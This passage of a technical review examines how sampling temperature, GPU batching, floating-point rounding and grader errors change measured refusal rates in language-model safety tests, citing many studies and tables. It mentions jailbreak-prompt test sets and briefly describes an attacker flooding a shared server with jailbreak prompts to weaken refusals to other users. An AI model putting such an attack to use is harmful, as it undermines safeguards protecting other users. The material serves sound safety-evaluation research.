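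How a grader treats incoherent text can reverse a result. StrongREJECT instructs its grader to count a response with no relevant content as a refusal, so incoherent responses raise the refusal rate. A program that only searches for phrases such as "I cannot" would count the same responses as answers, which would lower the refusal rate. Howard and colleagues avoid both errors by putting incoherent responses in a separate category.

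Most other studies have found more harmful answers at higher temperatures, but the effect varies widely between models. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) tested attacks at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. The attacks succeeded more often as the temperature rose in most models, though some stayed stable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 in fine-tuned models. Models built on Llama were always more harmful at 0.7, while those built on Mistral showed no discernible difference. Attack prompts probably bring many items close to a tie between refusing and answering, which would make temperature matter more in such tests than for Larsen's plain requests.

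### Newer and larger models

Howard and colleagues tested several models released in 2026, including three sizes of Gemma 4. They took the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding, drew ten samples of each, and counted the prompts with at least one coherent response that was not a refusal:

| Model | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
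| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

The share rises with temperature in every model, and incoherent text cannot explain the rise because the count excludes it. Newer or larger models do not have clearly lower shares. Qwen 3.8 27B, the largest of the seven, has the second-highest share at temperature 2.0. The models are not strictly comparable, though, because each ran with its own cut-off for unlikely tokens. Llama 3.1 8B had a special cut-off that kept its text coherent, which may account for some of its low figures.

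Results from other tasks suggest that much larger models could be more consistent. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. At a temperature of 1.0, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the same answer at least nine times on 50% of the questions, and Llama 3.3 70B did so on 94%. *Beacon* (2025), a test of whether models flatter their users, found GPT-4o and two other models largely stable at temperatures between 0.5 and 1.0. These findings may not apply to refusals, because a larger model has learned more facts, which makes the right answer to a factual question more probable relative to the wrong ones, but factual knowledge does not settle whether a borderline request should be refused.

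### Harmless prompts

The table of newer models includes only prompts that were refused under greedy decoding, so sampling could only reduce the number of refusals. Howard and colleagues also report results for all 2,650 of their prompts, of which 1,300 should be refused and 1,350 answered. The prompts come from three collections, which gives 21 combinations of model and collection. On the prompts that should be refused, the refusal rate was lower at a temperature of 2.0 than under greedy decoding in 18 of the 21 combinations. The largest drop was from 88.3% to 78.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on WildJailbreak. Incoherent responses, which count as failures to refuse here, can explain at most 7.2 of those 9.6 percentage points.

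There was no such trend on the harmless prompts, where the share of coherent answers rose in 11 combinations and fell in 10. Gemma 4 E4B, which had mistakenly refused many of the harmless prompts in the JailbreakBench collection, answered 76.6% of them at a temperature of 2.0, up from 71% under greedy decoding. Qwen 3.8 27B refused fewer harmful prompts at the higher temperature, but its answer rate on the safe prompts of XSTest fell from 94.4% to 82.8%. Even if 7.2% of its responses were incoherent, its mistaken refusals must have increased by more than four percentage points.

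## Why the same prompt can get different outputs at temperature zero

Some of Larsen's items flipped even at temperature zero. Greedy decoding repeats a response only if the server computes nearly the same logits each time. On a shared server, the logits often change slightly with the other requests in the batch, because the batch can affect the order in which numbers are added, and floating-point rounding makes the sum depend on that order.

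### Rounding makes the order of addition matter

Computers store most fractional numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and an exponent, like scientific notation. After each addition, the computer rounds the result to fit. Thinking Machines illustrates this with a format that keeps three significant digits. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which the format stores as 1250.

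Because of this rounding, floating-point addition is *non-associative*, meaning that regrouping a sum can change its result. For example, let 1e20 be a 1 followed by 20 zeros. A computer evaluates (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when added to so large a number, but it evaluates 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) as 0.1. When Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

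Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps few digits. Near 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128 apart, or about 0.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so adding 1 then gives 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much smaller steps, both orders give the same total.

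### How other users' requests change the order

Models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working in parallel. The program that carries out one operation on a GPU is called a *kernel*. A common explanation for varying outputs is the timing of the cores. If several cores use an operation called an atomic add to add their parts of a sum to one running total as soon as they finish, the order of the additions depends on which core finishes first.

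Thinking Machines accepts that this can happen but rejects it as the main cause. The kernels that models use to generate text typically contain no atomic adds, because they can give a whole sum to one core or combine the parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same result every time. The result did change with the batch size. Multiplying a single row by a matrix gave different numbers from multiplying the same row in a batch of 2,048 rows, although mathematically the other rows should not affect the result.

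On this account, the unpredictable part is the traffic, which sets the batch size and so the way the kernels split their sums.

Later work supports this explanation but adds exceptions. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested a matrix-multiplication kernel that uses atomic adds and got 50 different results in 50 runs in 15 of 18 cases. Some serving code still uses atomic adds. The batch-invariant mode of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, has to replace them in the code for LoRA, a method of attaching small fine-tuned additions to a model, according to vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) found variation even with one request at a time. On Nvidia's H100 GPU, a default attention kernel produced different texts for the same prompt,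 and disabling that kernel stopped the variation.

### Three operations that lose batch invariance

A kernel loses batch invariance when the batch size affects how it divides a sum. Thinking Machines identifies three operations in which this happens:

- **RMSNorm** rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using the average of their squares. In a large batch, each core can take a whole list and add its squares in a fixed order. In a small batch some cores would sit idle, so a fast kernel splits each list among several cores and then combines their partial sums.
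- **Matrix multiplication** produces a grid of numbers, each of which is a sum of products. A kernel usually cuts the grid into tiles and gives each tile to one core. A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 with tiles of 128 by 128 has only 64 tiles, too few to keep a large GPU busy, so the kernel may split the sums themselves (a method called split-K). For small batches it may also switch to a different hardware instruction, which can add in a different order.
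- **Attention**, which lets the model use earlier tokens when it computes the next one, adds over all those tokens. While the model writes, each request contributes only one new token at a time, so the kernel often splits the earlier tokens among cores. With 1,000 earlier tokens and four splits, each core handles 250. A different batch can lead to a different number of splits.

The batch-invariant version of attention fixes the size of the splits instead of their number. With a size of 256, the kernel always divides 1,000 tokens into three splits of 256 and one of 232, no matter how many other requests are in the batch.

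The length of the other requests in a batch, as well as their number, can change the output. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues kept the batch size constant and changed only the other prompts. With ordinary padding, which extends every prompt to the length of the longest, only 52.6% of pairs of greedy responses to the same prompt were identical.

In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how load affects the output of SGLang, another widely used serving program. They sent it the 1,319 maths problems of the GSM8K test at three levels of traffic, with greedy decoding. The text changed with the load on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 for Llama 3.1 70B, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16 respectively. Most differences were therefore in the wording or the intermediate steps, which suggests that counting changed texts would greatly overstate the number of changed refusal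 labels.

### From a rounding error to a different text

A rounding difference changes a greedy response only if it reverses the order of the two highest logits. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues traced one case to the 280th step of a response, where a token's logit fell from 24.625 to 24.5 and a competing token's logit became the highest. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so the logit had moved by the smallest possible amount. Random sampling would split such close choices almost evenly. If there were only two tokens and their logits differed by 0.125, the lower-ranked one would have a 46.9% chance of being drawn at a temperature of 1.0.

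Few token choices are close enough for batching to change them. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared Qwen2.5-0.5B's top token at 32,640 positions when the model processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 positions, or 0.19%. At all 62, the top token's lead over the runner-up had been below 0.05, which was true of only 4.3% of all positions.

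A small risk at each token still adds up over a long response. If each token has a probability q of changing, the probability that a response of L tokens changes somewhere is

1 − (1 − q)^L

If q is 0.1%, this probability is 2% for 20 tokens and 39% for 500. Cooper and colleagues used the same formula to predict how often responses would differ between types of GPU, and their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rates.

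After one token changes, the model continues from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time and then again under normal traffic. The two responses to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs shared almost no further stretches of text.

The first few tokens matter most for refusals. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) found that changing the batch size in BF16 changed the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, and that 25% were on different tokens by the 20th. The rates are probably lower in refusal tests. Khatri gave the models film reviews, text messages and questions as raw text, without the usual chat format, so many continuations may have been about equally likely. When a chat model receives a plainly harmful request, a refusal is usually much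 more likely than any other response.

### One prompt, 1,000 greedy responses

Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words that introduce Feynman's birthplace. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 must have diverged later to produce at least 72.

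Thinking Machines then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, and all 1,000 responses were identical. This is strong evidence that the lack of batch invariance caused the variation in that setup. But the test used only one prompt, so 80 different responses in 1,000 may not be typical. The responses also didn't diverge until the 103rd token, and a model without a separate reasoning stage usually settles whether to refuse well before then, so the example is a poor guide to refusals.

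### Twelve configurations and three number formats

Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware. They tested four models, two of which write out long reasoning before they answer. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types (Nvidia's L40S and A100), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They ran each configuration in BF16, FP32 and FP16, a 16-bit format with steps an eighth the size of BF16's.

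The table shows their results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. The accuracy figures are standard deviations across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. The length figures are each problem's standard deviation in tokens, averaged over the problems.

| Model | Accuracy: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | Length: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
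| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

The two reasoning models, at the top, vary far more than the others. Their responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long, compared with 2,048 for the other models, so they had many more chances to diverge.

With only 30 problems, 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three answers. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points in BF16, even though more than 90% of its responses differed between configurations. Some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and in the larger set these changes mostly cancelled out. In FP32, only 2.2% of the responses differed.

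Most pairs of configurations in these results also differ in the type or number of GPUs, so the results do not show how much a single server varies from one request to the next. Cooper and colleagues separated the effect of GPU type from variation between repeated runs. In BF16, 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and test, got a different greedy response on at least one pair of GPU types. On the same GPU, repeated runs differed in at most 25% of comparisons.

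### Other causes on the server

Outputs vary so much between GPU types because the software chooses different kernels for them and their hardware adds numbers in different ways. Splitting one model across several GPUs introduces another sum, since each GPU computes part of a result and the parts are then added together. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues split Gemma 3 4B across two GPUs and changed the other requests in the batch. All pairs of responses agreed when there were no other requests, but 72.4% agreed with a batch size of 2 and 21.8% with a batch size of 8.

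Caching can also change the order of addition. Many servers store the results they compute for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another request begins the same way. Xin and colleagues found that this reuse can change how the attention kernel groups the tokens. Sending the same prompt twice may therefore change the arithmetic, because the second request can reuse results stored during the first.

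A *mixture-of-experts* model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. Xin and colleagues describe how the kernel settings for this step may depend on the number of tokens in the batch. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues note that if experts have limited capacity, the system may drop tokens when too many go to one expert, so one user's tokens could displace another's. That would be a larger change than a rounding error, but they did not test it.

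Some servers use FP8, an 8-bit format, and scale the numbers to fit its narrow range. If one scale covers the whole batch, a large value in one request changes the rounding in all the others.

These effects can also disappear under some test conditions. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching changed the lead of the top token at about 54% of positions in texts of 256 tokens, but at none in texts of 512. A tester who used only the longer texts could wrongly conclude that the server was deterministic.

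Differences caused by a changed prompt can be mistaken for hardware effects. Llama 3.2's chat format, for example, inserts the current date into the system prompt. Cooper and colleagues found that when their runs extended past midnight, the new date alone could make up to 37.6% of responses differ in tests that otherwise showed no differences.

### Why a fixed seed does not remove the differences

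At a positive temperature, a fixed seed repeats the random draws, but the token probabilities can still differ between runs. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% in one configuration and 46.64% in another. If the range of draws that select "know" starts at 0, a draw of 0.48 picks "know" in the first configuration and a different token in the second. About 3% of all possible draws fall between the two probabilities.

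Batching can change the chosen token at more positions under sampling, even with a fixed seed, than under greedy decoding. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that batching shifts a token's probability noticeably when the probability is anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when it is close to 0 or 1. If a refusing opening has a probability of 70%, greedy decoding will pick it every time despite such shifts, but sampling with a fixed seed can pick a different opening if the shift moves the 70% cutoff past the random number drawn.

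The random number generator can also make outputs vary. Gond and colleagues note that the standard sampling function in PyTorch, which many of these systems run on, does not give repeatable results when the batch changes. SGLang's deterministic mode replaces it with a function that derives the randomness from each request's own seed. Even so, Xin and colleagues found that seeded responses changed in all 20 of their tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p, but stayed the same when every request used plain temperature sampling.

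These changes matter less for estimating a refusal probability than they seem to, because they mostly replace one random response with another from almost the same distribution. Yuan and colleagues argue that low precision adds variance even to averages over many samples. On MATH500, with four samples per problem, average accuracy varied more between configurations in BF16 than in FP32 for all four models. This is likely because the same seeds mostly reproduced the same responses across configurations in FP32, while the responses in BF16 were more like new draws. Repeating the same responses makes the averages more consistent but doesn't bring them closer to the true value.

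### Remedies and what they cost

The remedies require control of the server or the model, so a tester who only buys access to a commercial service cannot apply them. The most direct remedy is batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size. They are slower because no single way of splitting the work suits both small and large batches. Thinking Machines generated 1,000 short responses from Qwen3-8B in 26 seconds with standard vLLM, 55 seconds with its first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after improving the attention kernel.

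Both vLLM and SGLang now offer such a mode. In vLLM it is still a beta feature, which the operator has to switch on. It works on recent Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, and its developers have tested it on mixture-of-experts models as well as ordinary ones. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang's mode also works with cached prompts. Estimates of the cost vary widely:

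| Measured by | Program | Cost compared with the standard mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | vLLM with its own kernels | 1.6 times the run time |
| LMSYS | SGLang | 34% slower on average |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang | 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second |
| Qi, Reviriego and colleagues | vLLM | More than twice the response time |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang | 1.6 to 6.3 times the time per token |
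| Xin and colleagues | vLLM | 2.8 to 10.3 times the time per token |

The highest figures come from overloaded servers, where slower processing also lengthens the queue of waiting requests. Deterministic mode also slows the server for every user. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once, only one of which needed a repeatable response, SGLang's deterministic mode cut total output from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

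Newer systems reduce the slowdown by imposing fewer restrictions. Xin and colleagues' Detent keeps most of the fast kernels but prevents the batch from affecting which kernel the server uses. Its time per token was 1.01 to 1.22 times the standard. *CoRun* (2026) and BlockLock keep the kernels and pad requests so that the kernels always receive inputs of the same shape. BlockLock added 5.4% to 6.9% to vLLM's response time, but its guarantee holds only for a fixed batch size on a fixed setup.

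LLM-42, from Gond and colleagues, corrects the differences after they occur. The server generates tokens in the usual fast way, then recomputes a short stretch of them in a batch of fixed shape. It releases the tokens that match, discards everything from the first mismatch onwards and continues from the recomputed token. Only requests for a repeatable response go through this check. When 2% of requests were checked, the median response time rose from 2.15 to 2.21 seconds. The method is less attractive for a test in which every request needs the check. In that case, Xin and colleagues measured response times 3.9 to 5.1 times as long as Detent's.

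Higher precision makes rounding errors smaller, but FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of responses differed across their configurations. Neither method guarantees identical output, because a close enough tie can still flip. Cooper and colleagues estimate that making the errors ten times smaller makes flips about ten times rarer but never eliminates them.

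Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, combines FP32 calculation with a fixed order of addition in the model's matrix multiplications. Those multiplications gave exactly the same results on three types of GPU, which ordinary batch-invariant kernels do not ensure. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. Across 12 combinations of model and test, only one problem still got different responses on different GPUs, and they traced it to an attention kernel they had not replaced.

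Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty change the model instead of the server. They fine-tune it to have fewer near ties, by adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = usual loss + λ · max(0, m − g)

Here g is the top token's lead over the second, m is the target lead, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The target m is twice the size of a nearly worst-case rounding shift, and a token whose lead exceeds m adds no penalty. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same maths problems, the penalty reduced the number of changed tokens by 35%. The share of responses that differed between a batch of 1 and a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%.

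Accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points, and the benefit did not extend to programming tasks. The trained models had only about half a billion parameters or fewer, so the effect on larger ones is unknown. More fundamentally for a refusal test, fine-tuning produces a different model with its own refusal probabilities, so more repeatable responses from it would not show how often the original model refuses.

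## How often batching changes a refusal, and how many changes are grading errors

Batching often changes the wording of a greedy response but seldom changes whether the response is a refusal. Studies that compare two greedy runs find different labels on between a fraction of 1% and about 4% of safety items, and many of those differences are grading errors.

### The same item alone and in a batch

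*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports four linked studies of how often batching changes a refusal. The studies test a model on the same item under different serving conditions, always with greedy decoding, and count a flip when the labels given to its responses differ.

The first study graded 31,410 responses from three small models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. Its main part compared each item sent alone with the same item in batches of 2 to 32. Labels changed in 0.51% of comparisons on safety items and 0.14% on capability items, which were multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and science. The capability items were a control for how often batching changes labels when no refusal is involved. In a further check, the researchers sent each batch as a single list of prompts so that the arrival times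 of separate requests could not affect the result. Batching changed 0.80% of the safety labels in this check.

Most of the changed safety labels had nothing to do with refusing, so the gap between 0.51% and 0.14% does not by itself show that refusals are unusually fragile. *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), a fuller account of the same study, breaks the changes down by type of item. Of the 44 changed safety labels that remained after a first correction, 32 were on questions that test for social bias or for belief in common misconceptions. The other 12 were on jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's training. Eight of those went from refused to answered, and four went from answered to refused. None of the 44 was on a plain harmful request from AdvBench.

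The first correction removed five false flips, all on one AdvBench request. The grading program searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed refusals that contained a curly one. A reviewer later read 63 candidate changes by hand and accepted only 17 as real changes in behaviour. The other 46 were grading errors, such as a refusal that the program recognised in one wording but not another. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16%. This figure is rough, because nobody checked the reviewer's decisions and the paper does not give the number of comparisons behind it.

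The rate also depends on which items a tester chooses. The researchers repeated the test with 187 items per model, picked because they had flipped before or seemed close to flipping. Safety labels changed in 27 of 1,605 comparisons (1.68%), and capability labels in 5 of 1,200 (0.42%). The AdvBench requests again had no flips, this time in 390 comparisons. The flip rate was 1.1% for jailbreak prompts, 2.6% for bias questions and 3.1% for misconception questions. Between 7% and 11% of responses differed in wording from the response to the same item sent alone, so most wording changes did not affect the label.

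*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) later found a similar gap between changed texts and changed labels. It tested a way to speed up generation in which a small model proposes tokens and a larger one checks them. With greedy decoding, this method should give the same text as the larger model alone, apart from rounding differences. The text differed in 267 of 2,859 comparisons, but the safety label changed in only 10.

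### Fifteen models

The second study extended the batch-size test to more models. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026) gives the results for two groups, which together cover 15 models:

| Models | Changed safety labels | Changed capability labels |
|---|---|---|
| First seven | 0.63% | 0.47% |
| Eight more | 0.85% | 1.09% |
| All 15 | 0.75% | 0.80% |

Results from the first group of models seemed to confirm that batching affects safety labels more than other answers, but the second group had the opposite pattern. Across all 15 models, safety labels and other answers changed at nearly the same rate, so there is no good evidence that refusals are generally more sensitive to batching.

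Models differed widely in how often their safety labels changed, with no changes for TinyLlama 1.1B and changes in 2.39% of comparisons for Microsoft's phi-2. A low rate does not always mean that a model refuses consistently. SmolLM2 1.7B refused only 25 items when it received them alone, so there were few refusals for batching to remove. The type of safety training made no detectable difference, but a study of only 15 models could have missed a modest one.

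The best predictor of label changes across the 15 models was how often a model's text changed, with a correlation of 0.91. Grading errors could explain part of this correlation. When a model's wording changes more often, its decision has more chances to change, but a phrase-matching program also has more chances to mislabel a reworded refusal. The second study used only such a program, and nobody reviewed the label changes by hand. If only 27% of phi-2's label changes were real, as in the reviewed sample from the first study, its rate would be about 0.6% instead of 2.39%.

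### The other requests in the batch

An attacker might hope to weaken a model's refusals to other users by flooding a shared server with jailbreak prompts. The third study tested whether the content of the other requests matters. It sent 468 safety items to each of three small models, first alone and then with seven other requests. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 143* (2026) counts the labels that differed from the item's label when sent alone:

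| The seven other requests | Changes to the less safe label | Changes to the safer label |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 8 | 1 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 9 | 1 |
| A mixture of both | 11 | 1 |
| Requests that models usually refuse | 8 | 3 |

Each row covers 1,404 comparisons, so fewer than 1% of labels changed in any condition. No model's refusal rate moved by more than 1.1 percentage points. The study rules out a large effect, but it could reliably detect only changes of 4.7 points or more, so it may have missed a smaller one.

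The direction of the flips looks more worrying. Kadadekar reports that 28 of 31 went towards the less safe label, which for a harmful request means towards answering it. This count leaves out the last row of the table, but the split is still lopsided with that row included, at 36 of 42.

But the flips are not independent, because all four conditions are compared with the same responses to the items sent alone. One item that was narrowly refused when sent alone could add a flip to every row. The 42 flips may therefore come from far fewer items, which makes the imbalance weaker evidence than it appears.

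The content of the other requests in the batch does not seem to explain the imbalance either. When the researchers compared the harmless batches with each of the other three kinds, 14 labels became less safe and 12 became safer. The imbalance appears only when comparing items sent alone with items sent in a batch. This pattern may not hold for other models, because the second study found the opposite, with 159 flips towards refusing and 81 towards answering.

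The researchers could confirm that an item had shared a batch with the intended requests in only 22.1% of the cases they checked. In the rest, the server may have processed the item alone or with only some of those requests, which would hide part of any effect of batching.

### The same items with batch-invariant kernels

The fourth study tested whether the kernels caused the flips. Kadadekar took 55 items whose labels had changed in the first study and ran them again on an Nvidia H100 GPU, once with standard vLLM and once with its batch-invariant mode. In the standard mode, 25 texts and 22 labels changed, while none changed in the batch-invariant mode.

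This is strong evidence that the lack of batch invariance caused the flips in this setup. Some of the 22 flips may still have been grading errors, because keeping the text the same also prevents false flips caused by rewording. All 55 items were selected because they had flipped before, so 22 in 55 does not estimate how often ordinary items flip.

The first and fourth studies used only models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the fourth used a single version of vLLM on one type of GPU. Other serving programs may behave differently. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), changing only the serving program moved a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's result on JailbreakBench by 8.9 percentage points. That figure reflects all the differences between the programs, not just batching.

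### Repeated greedy runs on larger models

Two other studies repeated greedy runs on models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen ran each item five times at temperature zero, with a batch size of 32 and no settings to make the server deterministic, and found flip rates of 4.9% to 12.0%.

Text stability varied much more between models. All five responses were identical for 73.4% of items on Llama 3.1 8B but only 17.6% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Most items whose text varied still kept the same label. On Llama, 233 items had at least two different texts, and the label flipped for about 44 of them. On Qwen, the label flipped for 72 of 722 such items.

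In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated greedy runs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, some disguised with substitute characters. Only 12% to 58% of the responses were identical from one run to the next, yet just 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal labels changed. Label changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out, so overall refusal rates changed less than individual labels did.

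### Why the rates differ

The studies report very different rates partly because they count different things:

| Study | Comparison | Identical texts | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar, first study | Alone and in a batch | 90.5% to 94.3% | 0.51%, or about 0.16% after review |
| Zhang and colleagues | One run and a repeat | 12% to 58% | 1.0% to 4.3% |
| Larsen | Any difference among five runs | 17.6% and 73.4% | 4.9% to 12.0% |

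Larsen's stability index, the share of an item's samples that have its most common label, can be used to estimate how many items would change between just two runs. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero, the index averages 0.985, so 1.5% of all labels differ from their item's most common one. These labels all belong to the 5.1% of items that flipped, so a flipped item typically had one or two differing labels out of five. Two runs picked at random would disagree on such an item 40% of the time if one label differs and 60% if two do. An estimated 2.5% of all items, about half of those that flipped, would therefore change between two runs. The same method gives 2.4% for Gemma 3 12B, 4.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 5.7% for Qwen 3 8B.

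A tester who runs each item only once needs to know how often a single run gives the most common label. Larsen found that a single greedy run on Llama gave the most common of the five labels for 98.7% of items. That figure is based on labels from the study's other grader, Llama 3.1 70B, while the 5.1% is based on labels from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude's labels imply a similar figure of 98.5%.

The number of labels explains some of the remaining gap. Over all 20 samples, merging "partly answered" with one of the other two labels reduced Larsen's flip rate by 29%, and merging it with the other reduced the rate by 54%. A similar reduction at temperature zero would lower the estimates for two runs to about 1% to 4%, which matches the range Zhang and colleagues found.

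Kadadekar's rates are lower still, and the technical setup may be one reason. The first study used FP16 and stopped responses at 256 tokens. Zhang and colleagues used each model's native number format, BF16, and allowed 512 tokens. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed the top token at 45 of 32,640 positions in FP16 and at 320 in BF16. Longer responses also have more chances to diverge, though often only after the point that determines whether the model refuses.

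Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching effects disappeared at some text lengths and some batch sizes. With texts of 384 tokens, the effects were present at batch sizes of 8 and 16 but absent at 32. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty therefore argue that a flip rate is meaningless unless it is reported with the batch size and text length. For refusal labels, the number of runs, the labelling scheme and the choice of items also matter.

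### Different labels for the same text

The phrase-matching program in Kadadekar's studies always gives identical texts the same label, so it can create a false flip only when the wording changes. A language model used as a grader can also label identical texts differently, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did at its default temperature of 1.0. Larsen measured how often this happened on items whose five greedy responses were identical, where any flip must come from the grader.

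Claude gave mixed labels to 1 of the 643 items whose text never varied on Llama 3.1 8B, and to 9 of 154 on Qwen 2.5 7B. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature zero were therefore grading errors. The true number could be much higher, because this check cannot detect grading errors on items whose text varied. If Claude were as inconsistent on all 876 items as on these, it would produce about 51 flips on Qwen's responses but only one or two of the roughly 45 on Llama's. This is a rough guess, because items with stable text may be easier or harder to grade than the rest.

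Pairs of identical responses from all four temperatures show the same contrast, with the two labels differing for 0.44% of pairs from Llama and 3.61% from Qwen 2.5. A grader can therefore be much less consistent on one model's responses than on another's, so a tester cannot assume that a noise estimate for one model applies to another. Setting the grader's temperature to zero should help, but the grader is itself a language model on a shared server, so batching can still change its output.

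### Agreement between two graders

Larsen also compared the labels that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B gave to 35,005 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They agreed on 89.1%. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most responses were refusals and two graders that label nearly everything "refused" will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

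The graders agreed on 89.1% of the responses and would have agreed on 71.2% by chance, given how often each used each label. Kappa is therefore (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712), or 0.62, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found that language models often disagree when they grade the same response, and that how much they disagree depends on the safety criterion.

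When the two graders in Larsen's data disagreed, Llama 70B was usually the one that labelled the response as refused. It did so in 2,520 cases where Claude labelled the response as partly or fully answered, while the reverse happened in only 203 cases. As a result, the refusal rate for the same responses was 87.0% with Llama 70B and 80.4% with Claude. The flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B over all 20 samples was also higher with Llama 70B as the grader (32%) than with Claude (27.3%).

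When Larsen kept only the responses on which both graders agreed, the average flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This 9.3-point drop can't all be attributed to grading errors, because the filter can also remove real variation. Suppose a model gives 17 clear refusals and 3 hedged replies to the same request. If the graders disagree about the 3 hedged replies, the filter removes them and the item looks perfectly stable. The filter also leaves fewer labels per item, which reduces the chance of seeing a flip, but it keeps any errors that both graders make. The 17.5% could therefore be higher or lower than the rate a perfect grader would find.

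### How grading errors change a refusal rate

Grading errors affect the refusal rate of a whole test as well as the labels of single items. Let R be the true share of responses that are refusals. Let m be the share of refusals that the grader misses, and f the share of other responses that it wrongly labels as refusals. The expected refusal rate is then

observed rate = R(1 − m) + (1 − R)f

The first term is the refusals that the grader recognises, and the second is the false refusals.

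Zhang and colleagues compared their grader, GPT-5 mini, with two other language models on a sample of 200 responses, which gives an idea of how common these errors can be. False refusals made up 4.0% of cases in one comparison and 5.0% in the other, while missed refusals made up 5.1% and 4.3%. No person checked the labels, so the comparisons would not reveal errors that all three models share.

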